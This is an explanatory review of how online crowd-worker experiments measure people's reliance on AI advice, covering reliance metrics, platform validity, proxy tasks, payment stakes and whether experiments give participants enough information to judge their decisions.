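# Online experiments with crowd participants as a way to study human reliance on AI

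## How reliance on AI is measured, and who the online participants are

Doctors, loan officers and pilots make many decisions with a recommendation from an automated system, and they can err by following it or by overruling it. Much of the experimental evidence on how people handle such advice comes from short studies that run in a web browser. Researchers recruit participants through an online platform, pay them a few dollars or pounds, and record how they respond to advice that is sometimes wrong. Few of the participants have any training in the decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments of this type, 20 of which used lay people or crowd workers. The average study had about 309 participants, and seven studies simulated the AI instead of running one. Whether the results carry over to working professionals depends on what the experiments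 measure and who takes part.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance means acting on the output of an AI or other automated system. Trust is an attitude, and a person can have one without the other. According to Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

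People also rely on things they do not much trust. *Trust Us*, a paper that tries to reconcile the two most cited definitions of trust, models willingness to rely as trust weighed against perceived risk. This complicates online studies, because participants can follow advice they do not much trust if a mistake costs them only a few pence.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on the system correlated at r = 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. Stated reliance accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour, so asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for observing their behaviour.

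Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See describe a case of overreliance on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe underreliance in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This standard is demanding, because a person who could always tell whether the system was right would have little need for its advice.

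### The advice trial

The usual experiment follows the judge-advisor system, in which a participant answers a question, sees advice, and answers the same question again. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, ran a typical version with 249 participants. Each participant read a short passage with a question about its logic and picked one of four options. They then saw the same problem with their choice marked and the AI's suggestion added, and could keep or change their answer. In each batch of six questions, the advice was right on four and misleading on two. The researchers locked the submit button for 30 seconds per question, and they hid three instructions in the texts, such as an order to select answer B, to catch participants who were not reading.

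The same procedure can be used with numerical estimates. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) showed participants ten photographs of crowds and asked how many people were in each. After a first guess, participants saw a suggested number and guessed again. One group was told that the number came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images, and the other that it was the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, both groups actually saw the true count, so only the label differed. Participants moved further towards the number when it was attributed to an algorithm.

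Some experiments show the advice together with the question, which is closer to how a navigation app works. Raees and Papangelis counted four studies that did this and 20 that asked for an answer first (a few did both). Without a first answer, researchers can't tell whether a participant followed the advice or would have said the same thing anyway. Adding a comparison group that gets no advice lets them estimate the average effect of the advice, but not whether a particular participant followed it.

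Asking participants for an answer first makes them think before they see the AI's advice. He and colleagues describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues that used this step as one of three remedies for overreliance. The remedies worked better than simple explanations of the AI's reasoning. Participants in a two-step experiment therefore probably overrely on the AI less than they would if they saw its advice from the start.

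### The common measures, worked through on ten trials

Suppose a participant estimates the chance, out of 100, that each of ten borrowers will repay a loan. An estimate above 50 counts as a prediction of repayment. The numbers below are invented.

| Trial | Outcome | First estimate | AI's estimate | Final estimate | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | 70 | 80 | 75 | 0.50 |
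| 2 | defaulted | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.00 |
| 3 | repaid | 60 | 80 | 70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | repaid | 40 | 80 | 70 | 0.75 |
| 5 | defaulted | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 6 | repaid | 30 | 80 | 80 | 1.00 |
| 7 | defaulted | 80 | 30 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 8 | repaid | 60 | 20 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 9 | defaulted | 20 | 70 | 30 | 0.20 |
| 10 | defaulted | 70 | 70 | 70 | undefined |

The AI is right on trials 1 to 7 and wrong on trials 8 to 10. Five of the participant's initial predictions are right, and seven of their final predictions are, the same number as the AI. The common measures have the following values.

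| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI ÷ all answers | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ trials with initial disagreement | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Weight of advice | distance from first to final estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to advice, averaged over trials | 4.4/9 = 0.49 |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to right advice ÷ trials with a wrong first answer and right advice | 3/4 = 0.75 |
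| Relative self-reliance | right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ trials with a right first answer and wrong advice | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Overreliance | final answers that match wrong advice ÷ trials with wrong advice | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Underreliance | final answers that reject right advice ÷ trials with right advice | 1/7 = 0.14 |

Weight of advice needs numerical answers. A value of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved halfway towards it, and 1 that she adopted it. Trial 10 has no value because her first estimate equalled the advice, so the denominator is zero. Bogert and colleagues drop such cases, along with ratios above two. Their formula uses absolute distances, so a participant who moves away from the advice also gets a positive weight, which is a flaw if many people do it. The measure does detect small movements. On trial 7 the participant moved a fifth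 of the way towards the AI's advice but still predicted repayment, which every other measure in the table counts as no reliance.

Trial 10 also raises both the participant's agreement fraction and her overreliance score, even though she made the same mistake as the AI before seeing any advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the two relative measures, which exclude such trials because they count only cases where the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right.

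A second participant gives the same first answers and gets the same advice, but switches on trials 4, 5, 8 and 9. Her agreement fraction is again 0.80 and her switch fraction again 0.67, so these two measures don't distinguish her from the first participant. But she accepted right advice only two times out of four and wrong advice both times, so her relative AI reliance is 0.50, her relative self-reliance is zero, and she ends with five right predictions instead of seven.

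In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The intervals were wide (0.3 to 32.9 per cent for the gain, 1.0 to 24.6 per cent for the loss), but the pattern suggests that examples made people more willing to follow advice, whether right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) separates trials with right and wrong advice for this reason. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain did not come from participants catching more of the AI's errors, since they overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance.

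A weakness of the relative measures is that they can depend on very few trials. In the worked example, the participant's self-reliance score depends on two. In the batches that He and colleagues used, two of the six suggestions were misleading, so a participant's score on one batch can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If she got both of those questions wrong on her own, she has no score. Averaging over hundreds of people reduces this problem, but claims about individuals based on so few trials deserve little weight.

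### From student laboratories to online platforms

Psychologists traditionally tested undergraduates, who took part for course credit or small payments. The supply of students rose and fell with the semester, and a large study could take months or years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs such as transcription, let researchers avoid these limits. Computer scientists used it first, then psychologists and economists. *Crowdsourcing Samples in Cognitive Science* (Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports that by 2017, 24 per cent of articles in the journal *Cognition* mentioned Mechanical Turk or a similar marketplace, up from 5 per cent or fewer five years earlier.

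A researcher on Mechanical Turk posts a task with a description and a price. Workers choose tasks from a list and can return them unfinished. When a worker submits a task, the researcher either approves the work and pays for it or rejects it without paying. Each worker has an approval rating, the share of their past tasks that were approved, and researchers commonly exclude anyone below 95 per cent. Researchers can learn little from a newcomer's rating, because the platform sets it at 100 per cent until the worker has completed 100 tasks. They can also screen workers by country or set their own entry conditions. Workers are paid per task, often with a bonus for accuracy. Bogert and colleagues, for example, paid participants $1.50, plus a 50-cent bonus for the most accurate fifth.

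Researchers filter participants again after collecting the data. Bogert and colleagues began their first experiment with 611 people and analysed 530. They removed duplicate internet addresses, people who failed checks on attention or on whether they had noticed the source of the advice, and three people who withheld consent. They also removed 14 participants who had always taken the advice completely or always ignored it. Some of those 14 were presumably clicking through without considering the advice, but others may have been the most extreme cases of over- or underreliance in the sample, and the data don't show which were which.

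The pool of workers is also small. Stewart and colleagues cite an estimate that the average laboratory was drawing on about 7,300 workers, with much overlap between laboratories, although Amazon claimed more than 500,000 were registered. Tasks go to whoever arrives first, so small studies fill up with the quickest and most practised workers. The median worker reported taking part in about 160 academic studies in the previous month. A small group supplied a large share of the data, and some stayed for years.

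Participants' experience with earlier studies affects results. Many workers already knew the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. More experienced workers scored higher on it but did no better on new puzzles with the same logic. Workers also became good at spotting attention checks, and people who took part twice in the same two-condition experiment showed smaller effects the second time. None of these findings comes from an advice experiment, but such experiments seem vulnerable to the same problem. Someone who has taken part in several has good reason to expect that some of the advice is deliberately wrong, and may check it more carefully than a newcomer would. Researchers can exclude their own past participants through the platform's entry conditions, but they cannot easily know what experiments other laboratories have run.

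Depending on one company was also risky. Amazon raised its prices in 2016 and at times cut off researchers and workers outside the United States. Prolific, where He and colleagues recruited, was built for academic studies and had more European members. It was one of several alternatives that did well in early evaluations. Researchers were not yet worried about AI-written answers.

### Which laboratory results Mechanical Turk reproduced

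*Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* (Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis, 2013) tested the platform by rerunning classic experiments on it. The reaction-time effects appeared clearly. In the Stroop task, where people name the colour a word is shown in, the online participants took 1,152 milliseconds when the word spelled a different colour and 859 when it matched. Switching between two tasks slowed them by 225 milliseconds. Distracting letters beside a target (the flanker task) slowed them by 70, and a target on the opposite side from the correct key (the Simon task) by 47. Even a cueing effect of about 15 milliseconds was detectable despite the variety of home computers, as was the attentional blink, in which people tend to miss a second target that closely follows a first.

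Masked priming did not fully replicate online. In the laboratory, an arrow that flashes for 16 to 48 milliseconds slows people's response to a matching arrow that follows, while a longer flash speeds it up. Crump and colleagues found no effect online at 64 milliseconds or below, and responses sped up as expected only at 80 and 96 milliseconds. Web browsers probably could not time the display precisely enough. This limitation hardly matters for research on reliance, where participants look at advice for seconds.

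In the category learning experiments, online participants sorted eight shapes into two groups by trial and error, under rules of varying difficulty. They learned the easiest rule about as fast as laboratory participants had. On the harder rules, their error rate levelled off near 20 per cent, while the laboratory group's had fallen below 10 per cent on all but the hardest. Raising the pay from 75 cents to $2 plus a bonus of up to $2.50 cut the dropout rate from about 25 to 11 per cent but did not change learning. A short quiz on the instructions, which participants had to repeat until they got everything right, did improve learning. The results were then closer to the laboratory's, but the hardest rule still took longer to learn online.

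An advice experiment resembles category learning more than the Stroop task, because participants have to understand what the AI does and remember how it performed on earlier trials. Early online data were weakest on tasks with these demands. Later comparisons were more favorable to Mechanical Turk. Stewart and colleagues describe a project that tested 13 effects from social psychology and decision-making, and each was either present in both student and Mechanical Turk samples or absent from both. This agreement does not show that crowd workers can stand in for professionals such as loan officers, because students are no closer to being professionals than crowd workers are.

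### Validity and fidelity

Researchers judge experiments on four kinds of validity. Internal validity is the extent to which differences in the results came from what the researchers varied. The experiment by Bogert and colleagues has strong internal validity because participants were randomly assigned to see different labels, and nothing else about the advice changed. A study of long explanations would have weaker internal validity if impatient participants quit when they saw the explanations, since the two groups would then differ in patience as well as in what they had read.

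A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. In trial 10 of the worked example, the participant agreed with the AI without relying on it, so agreement fraction fails to measure reliance there.

External validity is the extent to which results hold for other people, tasks and settings, such as whether experienced loan officers would treat the AI's estimates as the online participants did. *The testing effect for mediator final test cues* (2016) points out that crowd samples have one advantage over student samples here, because they vary more in age, ethnicity and economic background. The same paper notes that mixed participants in uncontrolled surroundings also produce noisier data, which shrinks standardised effect sizes.

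Ecological validity concerns how closely the task and setting match the real activity. A loan officer may have a customer waiting and a manager who will ask about defaults, while an online participant has one page of text and perhaps a small bonus. Stewart and colleagues report that about a fifth of workers had the television on. Running the same web page with real loan officers would address doubts about external validity but not about ecological validity.

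When an experiment simulates a machine or a workplace, researchers also have to decide how good the simulation needs to be. Roberts, Stanton and colleagues call simulator fidelity a poorly understood construct and complain that writers use its terms interchangeably. Physical and functional fidelity are two of the three meanings worth distinguishing. In a simulated cockpit with an automated engine-fire warning, physical fidelity means that the panel looks right and the alarm sounds right. Functional fidelity means that the simulation behaves like the real cockpit, so the warning is false as often as a real one and shutting down the engine has the proper effect on the aircraft.

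Psychological fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the thinking and pressure of the real situation. StatPearls, a medical reference work, describes it in terms of emotion, with the participant responding as if the event were real. Workload also matters for reliance, since a pilot with three other tasks may accept a warning that she would otherwise have checked. A browser simulation can reproduce the false-alarm rate exactly and show a photograph of the panel, but it has much more trouble making a participant at home hesitate before shutting down an engine.

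## A nutrition task: when the question asked changes the result

Measures such as relative AI reliance only work if participants make a decision of their own. Many studies of explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their output) instead show participants a case with an explanation and ask them to predict what the AI will say. Researchers call this a proxy task, because it stands in for the decision the system is supposed to support. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used the same food pictures and simulated AI in a proxy task and in a task where people made the decision themselves. Participants preferred one version of the AI in the proxy task and the other in the decision task.

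### Two experiments with the same plates of food

Both experiments ran on Mechanical Turk and used 24 photographs of meals. For each meal, the AI supposedly judged whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. For half the meals, the explanation was four photographs of plates the AI supposedly considered similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had supposedly recognised. The paper calls the first kind of explanation inductive and the second deductive.

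The researchers prepared all the output themselves, without using an AI to analyze the pictures, and put mistakes in it. For example, for a plate of churros with chocolate, the photographs in the output showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Participants could spot the error by comparing these photographs with the plate.

In the proxy experiment, participants predicted the AI's decision. They saw the true fat content because the researchers wanted to test participants' understanding of the AI, not their knowledge of nutrition. The researchers recruited 200 people and excluded 17 who failed common-sense questions such as what colour the sky is, leaving 183. Participants earned $2 for about seven minutes of work.

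In the decision experiment, participants judged the fat content themselves and earned $5 for about ten minutes. The researchers kept 102 of 113 recruits. Eighteen worked without AI, 19 saw recommendations with no explanation, and 65 saw recommendations with both types of explanation, one in each half of the experiment. The researchers then gave the decision task to 11 people in person and asked them to think aloud. Most were graduate students, and all were aged 23 to 29.

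| | Proxy task (183 people) | Decision task (65 people) | Decision task, thinking aloud (11 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI with example photographs | 62% | 37% | 8 of 11 |
| Trusted the AI with example photographs more | 58% | 35% | 9 of 11 |
| Trust rating out of 5, photographs against ingredients | 3.55 against 3.40 | 3.44 against 3.68 | not reported |
| Accuracy overall, photographs against ingredients | 64% against 64% | no significant difference | not reported |
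| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, photographs against ingredients | 40% against 41% | 63% against 48% | not reported |

In the proxy column, accuracy means correct predictions of the AI, and the last row covers cases with a faulty explanation. In the decision column, accuracy means correct answers about the food. The researchers repeated both online experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

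Participants' ratings also did not match their behaviour in the decision experiment. They trusted the AI more with ingredient lists than with photographs and found it more helpful, yet they missed more of its errors. A designer who went by their ratings would have chosen the version that led to more mistakes. The ratings from the proxy task favoured the photographs, which were better for catching errors, but this agreement looks like luck, since participants in the proxy task were equally accurate with both.

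Each question had two possible answers, so a wrong answer after wrong advice always matched the AI. By the simple measure, overreliance was therefore 37 per cent with photographs and 52 per cent with ingredient lists. However, participants gave no answer before seeing the advice, and people who worked without AI were right only 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Many participants would probably have made the same mistakes on their own. That should affect both explanations about equally, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

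The evidence that explanations helped at all is weaker. Accuracy was 74 per cent with explanations and 68 per cent with recommendations alone. The reported p-value was 0.02, meaning a gap at least this large would arise about one time in 50 if explanations had no effect. But the test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, and only 19 people were in the group without explanations, so the gain is less certain than the p-value suggests.

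### Why the preference reversed

Buçinca and colleagues think the result reversed because people predicting the AI must study the explanation, which is their main clue to what it will do, whereas people judging a meal can glance at the plate, read the recommendation and move on. In the proxy task, where participants could not avoid the work, 61 per cent said that the ingredient lists took more thought, and participants preferred the easier explanation. The researchers suspect that many participants in the decision task followed the recommendation without checking the ingredients, and that the more demanding explanation also made the AI seem more competent. One participant, thinking aloud, reasoned that an AI able to recognise steak must know more about its fat content than the participant did.

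The think-aloud results partly fit this account. These participants made decisions about food, but their preferences matched those from the proxy task, perhaps because talking about the explanations made them pay attention. If so, thinking aloud, a standard method for studying how people use a system, changes how they use it. But the group was small and mostly graduate students, so the match may have come from who they were. They also agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they saw photographs, the opposite of the online result.

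Attention is therefore a plausible but unproven cause. The researchers did not measure whether participants read the explanations. They also recruited separately for the two online experiments and paid different amounts in each, so the task was not the only difference. Whatever the cause, ratings from people who predict an AI's answers are poor evidence of how people will judge or use it when they have a decision to make.

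### A more realistic test with fraud analysts

The problem remains when professionals replace crowd workers. Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts review online purchases and found that explanations significantly improved accuracy. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, recruited the same analysts, gave them new transactions from the same retailer, and made the task more like their job.

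In the earlier study, half of the transactions were fraudulent, against 15 per cent in the cases that analysts normally review. Analysts could only accept or reject a purchase, whereas at work they can also pass a suspicious one to a senior colleague. The earlier study also scored them on accuracy, which treats every mistake alike. Blocking a genuine $20 order counts the same as letting through a $2,000 fraud. The new study used a measure called percent dollar regret:

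revenue lost through wrong decisions ÷ revenue that perfect decisions would have brought in

The calculation weights each mistake by the value of the purchase and the likely consequences of the mistake. When an analyst blocks a genuine order, the customer may pay another way or never come back, so the loss includes a share of future sales. When an analyst lets a fraud through, the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge to the card processor and may attract more fraud.

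With these changes, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of three popular explanation methods improved the analysts' performance. They changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered, and a handful of analysts at one retailer is limited evidence. But the conclusion changed even though both studies involved the same people and the same type of work.

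### How common simplified studies are

Nearly all the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants, and about a third simulated the AI. In about 45 per cent, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Half of the studies acknowledged such limits. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of participants who decide on college admissions but don't do so in real life, and argues that people with no stake in a task put in less effort.

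Twenty of the 22 studies collected ratings, as many as used lay participants. All 22 measured behaviour, because Raees and Papangelis, who started from 729 search results, left out papers that didn't. Their sample therefore comes from the field's more careful studies and can't show how many studies rely on ratings alone.

*A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) gives a broader count of proxy tasks, covering 127 papers on decisions made with AI, published between January 2019 and August 2022. It puts the share of proxy tasks at 14 per cent in its results and 25 per cent in its discussion, without explaining the difference, but by either figure most studies had participants make a decision.

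The decisions were often simple. Salimzadeh and colleagues scored each task on how many pieces of information a participant has to process, how many steps the task takes, and how much either changes along the way. The nutrition task scored 3, 24 and 0. The three pieces of information are presumably the picture, the recommendation and the explanation, and the 24 steps are the 24 meals. The average task had about seven pieces of information. Tasks with more than nine tended to resemble real problems and require expertise. Salimzadeh and colleagues report that only three of the papers had considered complexity when designing the task.

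Their scores are a rough guide to realism. They don't measure what is at stake, so a later nutrition task got the same information score as a clinical decision about a child. A long list of simple questions also counts as complex on the second scale, although few professionals decide 100 cases in one sitting.

### From an "AI" label to a working product

The choice of whether to use a real AI is separate from the choice of task and participants. In *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, Alekseev and Strobel (2026) sort studies by whether the AI is only a label, whether someone built it just for research, and whether people use it in a controlled setting or its normal one.

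| Type | The AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A label, with no AI behind it | Participants trade after hearing that algorithms may be in the market, but none are |
| Stylised | A program built for research | Participants choose between their own forecasts of MBA students' success and those of a simple statistical model |
| Quasi-natural | A system built for other purposes, in a controlled setting | Management consultants do set tasks with GPT-4 |
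| Natural | A system built for other purposes, in normal use | Customer support staff get suggested replies from an AI assistant at work |

The crowd-counting experiment by Bogert and colleagues is conceptual. Both groups saw the true count, but under different labels. The nutrition AI falls between conceptual and stylised, because participants saw specific advice but no program produced it.

With a pretend AI, researchers can decide how often it is wrong, on which cases, and with what explanation, and they can show every participant the same errors. Getting similar control over a real model can take extra work. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants on Prolific predicted whether students would drop out of their studies. In the first round, the researchers scripted the advice so that it was right on 11 of 15 cases. For the second round, they trained a real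 model but had to limit its training to keep it at the same accuracy.

Researchers who control an algorithm's accuracy can also find effects that they would miss with a single commercial product. Alekseev and Strobel describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened job applications with algorithms of different quality. Recruiters with better algorithms made less effort and were less accurate than those with worse ones. The participants were professionals, but the experiment counts as stylised because the algorithms came from a research project, not a hiring product.

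Scripted errors, however, may not resemble those of a working system. A person who uses a real system for months may learn where it fails, but a script has no underlying weakness to discover unless the researchers write one in. For example, one participant who thought aloud during the nutrition task had concluded that the AI judged food by shape and colour, and could not understand why it recognised some desserts and failed on another. Buçinca and colleagues found that errors that seemed inconsistent in this way damaged trust more. Real systems also make baffling mistakes, but researchers decide how baffling the mistakes of a scripted system are.

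### The case for simple tasks

A simple task can separate causes that occur together in real life. Trading algorithms affect a market through the orders they place and through what human traders believe about them. An experiment can isolate the effect of belief by announcing algorithms without letting any trade. Alekseev and Strobel point out that this would be impossible if real algorithms were trading too. They don't rank their four types, and they suggest combining them, for example by finding an effect with a commercial system and then using a purpose-built one to find out why it happens.

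Proxy tasks also suit some questions, such as whether people have an accurate picture of how the AI decides, which matters to someone who has to audit it. To test this, *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still asks participants to predict the AI's output, and also to change one attribute of a case so that the output changes. A good score on these tasks is not evidence that people will use the AI's advice well.

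Researchers also choose tasks for practical reasons. Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, and Salimzadeh and colleagues note that researchers simplify tasks, or choose familiar ones, so that crowd workers can do them. Buçinca and colleagues accept that realistic studies take time and money, and call for cheaper methods that predict their results. Food is a sensible choice for these reasons, because it is familiar and participants need no training. But familiarity did not make participants good at estimating fat content, and people who perform at chance have little basis for overruling an AI. The student dropout study avoided this problem by testing the task beforehand in a laboratory, where people got a little under 70 per cent of cases right. That left room for the AI to help and for participants to notice its errors.

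A task can also be too easy for explanations to matter. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments to estimate how much useful information the explanations added to what participants could already work out. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, most types of explanation added almost nothing, so the experiment had little chance of showing a benefit. Researchers can check for this in advance by testing a small group without explanations and looking at which cases the group gets wrong.

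## A fake-review task: pay, pressure and effort

A participant on a flat fee earns the same whether or not she checks the AI's advice. If people check more when they have something to lose, online studies could overstate how often people follow wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested this by putting some participants' bonuses at risk. Their first results suggested that pressure improved reliance, but a larger follow-up did not support that.

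### The experiment and its follow-up

Participants on Mechanical Turk read 16 hotel reviews, averaging 417 words, and judged whether each was genuine or written to deceive. For each review, they gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and answered again, without learning whether they were right. The AI was a simple text classifier with 86 per cent accuracy on its test data, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Participants did not know the AI's accuracy on the test data or on the reviews they read.

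Every participant received a base payment of $5 for about half an hour. One group expected fixed pay. The other also expected a bonus that would shrink with each mistake, a design the researchers chose because people tend to react more strongly to losing money than to gaining it. On eight "high-stakes" reviews, the bonus started at $2 and each wrong answer cost 80 cents, so three mistakes reduced it to zero. On eight "low-stakes" reviews, it started at $1 and each wrong answer cost 10 cents. In the end, the researchers paid everyone the same $5 bonus.

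The first experiment had 85 usable participants, 40 on fixed pay and 45 with money at risk. When their first answer was wrong, participants with money at risk switched to correct advice more often than those on fixed pay, but only on the high-stakes reviews. They were no better than the fixed-pay group at resisting wrong advice on those reviews, and were worse at resisting it on the low-stakes ones. Accuracy was 49 per cent with money at risk and 48 per cent without.

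The improvement was also tiny, with an effect size of 0.023 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that everyone in one group scored higher than everyone in the other. An effect that small could hardly produce the p-value of 0.008 with 85 people, so the test probably counted each answer as independent, as in the nutrition experiment. Haduong and Smith also rejected about three quarters of all submissions for failed attention checks, distraction or AI-written answers. This is a particular problem in a study of effort because it removed the people least willing to try.

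In a second experiment, with 76 people, the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction. The gain on right advice was no longer significant, and participants with money at risk were again worse than the fixed-pay group at resisting wrong advice on the low-stakes reviews.

For a revised version of the paper in 2025, Haduong and Smith recruited 302 people on Prolific. Participants now earned 50 cents for a right answer and lost 80 cents for a wrong one, though some reviews had a time limit instead. They saw highlighted words, a short explanation written by ChatGPT, or no explanation. This time the researchers rejected the hypothesis that pressure improves reliance. In their statistical model, pressure was associated with slightly lower accuracy and less resistance to wrong advice, and had no clear effect on the use of right advice. The researchers removed the claim of improvement from the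 paper's title.

Johnson (2025), in a different paper also called *Raising the Stakes*, found a similar pattern with 52 participants on Prolific. They diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75 per cent. The other group was told that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90 per cent. The second group spent longer on each case with the AI's advice, but followed wrong advice more often and was no more accurate. People who took longer were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong, but only in the low-stakes group.

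Johnson suggests that people who were unsure of their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. But the typical participant in each group gave the task the top rating for importance, so it is unclear how much the story about the disease changed what they felt was at stake.

### When accepting advice unchecked makes sense

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they gain from being right. For example, few people send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss, although they may use one for other emails.

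Suppose an AI is right on 80 per cent of cases, and a participant who checks its advice carefully can raise that to 90 per cent. Checking takes 45 seconds, and she could earn $12 an hour on other tasks, so each check costs her 15 cents. Checking pays if:

bonus per right answer × gain in accuracy > time spent checking × value of her time

| Bonus per right answer | Expected gain from checking | Cost of checking | Better choice |
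|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat fee) | 0 cents | 15 cents | Accept |
| 5 cents | 0.5 cents | 15 cents | Accept |
| 50 cents | 5 cents | 15 cents | Accept |
| $2 | 20 cents | 15 cents | Check |

For a participant who cares only about money, checking is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds $1.50 per answer. Below that, she accepts everything and her overreliance score is 100 per cent, although she has judged her own interests correctly. If a clear explanation cut the check to three seconds, a bonus of just over 10 cents would be enough. The bonus needed is also smaller when the AI is worse. If the AI were right only half the time and she could still reach 90 per cent by checking, the bonus would need to exceed about 38 cents with the original checking time.

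By the same arithmetic, the pressure in the first fake-review experiment was weak. A participant who guessed on every review could expect to keep about 9 cents of the $2 bonus and 60 cents of the $1 bonus. Raising accuracy from 50 to 60 per cent would have added about 14 cents on the high-stakes set and 8 cents on the low-stakes set. At the study's rate of $20 an hour, 14 cents pays for about 25 seconds of work, or three seconds per review. Participants who expected to do much better than chance had more reason to try, and few people work out such sums, but the high stakes were high mainly in comparison with the low-stakes set.

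Money can also only help if effort leads to better answers. Several participants in the fake-review experiments said they had guessed because they could find no clues in the text. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes, where people can find errors by looking. A simulated AI suggested the exit, and among 114 participants, overreliance fell as the bonus for a right answer rose. This difference may explain the conflicting results, though no one has varied pay and ease of checking together across these tasks. Bonuses don't always work in mazes either, and the next section describes an experiment where a cash bonus failed.

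The effort of checking could also be why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that checking an explanation that lists a meal's ingredients takes about as much effort as judging the meal without help. In their own maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check, but not when the maze was easy.

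### What participants need to know before anyone can call them biased

In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can fault participants' decisions only if the participants had enough information to work out the best one. The best decision here is the best one given what the person knew, which may not be the one that turns out well. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast says rain has not made a bad decision, even if the day stays dry.

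A study therefore has to specify four things and tell participants about them. The table shows all four for a flight-booking example from the paper and for the 2024 fake-review experiments.

| What to specify | Flight booking | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| States: what may be true | The flight will be delayed or on time | The review is genuine or fake |
| Actions: what the participant can do | Book or don't book | Answer "genuine" or "fake" |
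| Information: what she sees, and how it relates to the truth | Flight details, the AI's prediction, and past flights with their outcomes | The review and the AI's prediction, but not how often the AI is right or how many reviews are fake |
| Scoring rule: what each action earns in each state | Booking: +$0.50 if on time, −$1 if delayed. Not booking: −$0.50 if on time, +$0.80 if delayed | Stated for the group with money at risk; no reward for accuracy in the fixed-pay group |

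The scoring rule can change which answer is best. Suppose a participant learns that a flight has a 60 per cent chance of being on time. She would lose 10 cents on average by booking it and gain 2 cents by not booking. Her better choice is not to book, even though the flight will probably be on time. A researcher who counted only whether she acted on the AI's prediction of "no delay" would record this choice as underreliance.

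Participants in the fake-review experiments lacked information they needed to decide when to follow the classifier. A participant who knew that it was right 86 per cent of the time on its test data, and that people do little better than chance, would sensibly have followed it on every review. She would have been wrong on half of them because of how the researchers chose the reviews. The experiments can still show that one payment scheme led to different behaviour from another, since Hullman and colleagues accept comparisons between randomly assigned groups. Researchers can also count how often people followed wrong advice, but the count does not show that following it was a poor decision.

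When participants have the information they need, researchers can ask where they went wrong. Participants may have started with a false idea of how common each outcome is, misread the display, drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or picked an action that did not fit their own beliefs. Without that information, participants fill the gaps with different assumptions, which researchers can't separate from errors of judgement.

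Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, against this standard. The standard applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

| Finding | Studies (of 39) |
|---|---|
| Gave enough information in every condition | 7 |
| Gave enough information in some conditions | 3 |
| Did not give enough information | 25 |
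| Reported too little to tell | 4 |
| Used the same scoring rule for paying participants and analysing results | 7 |
| Paid a flat fee for accurate and inaccurate answers alike | 14 |

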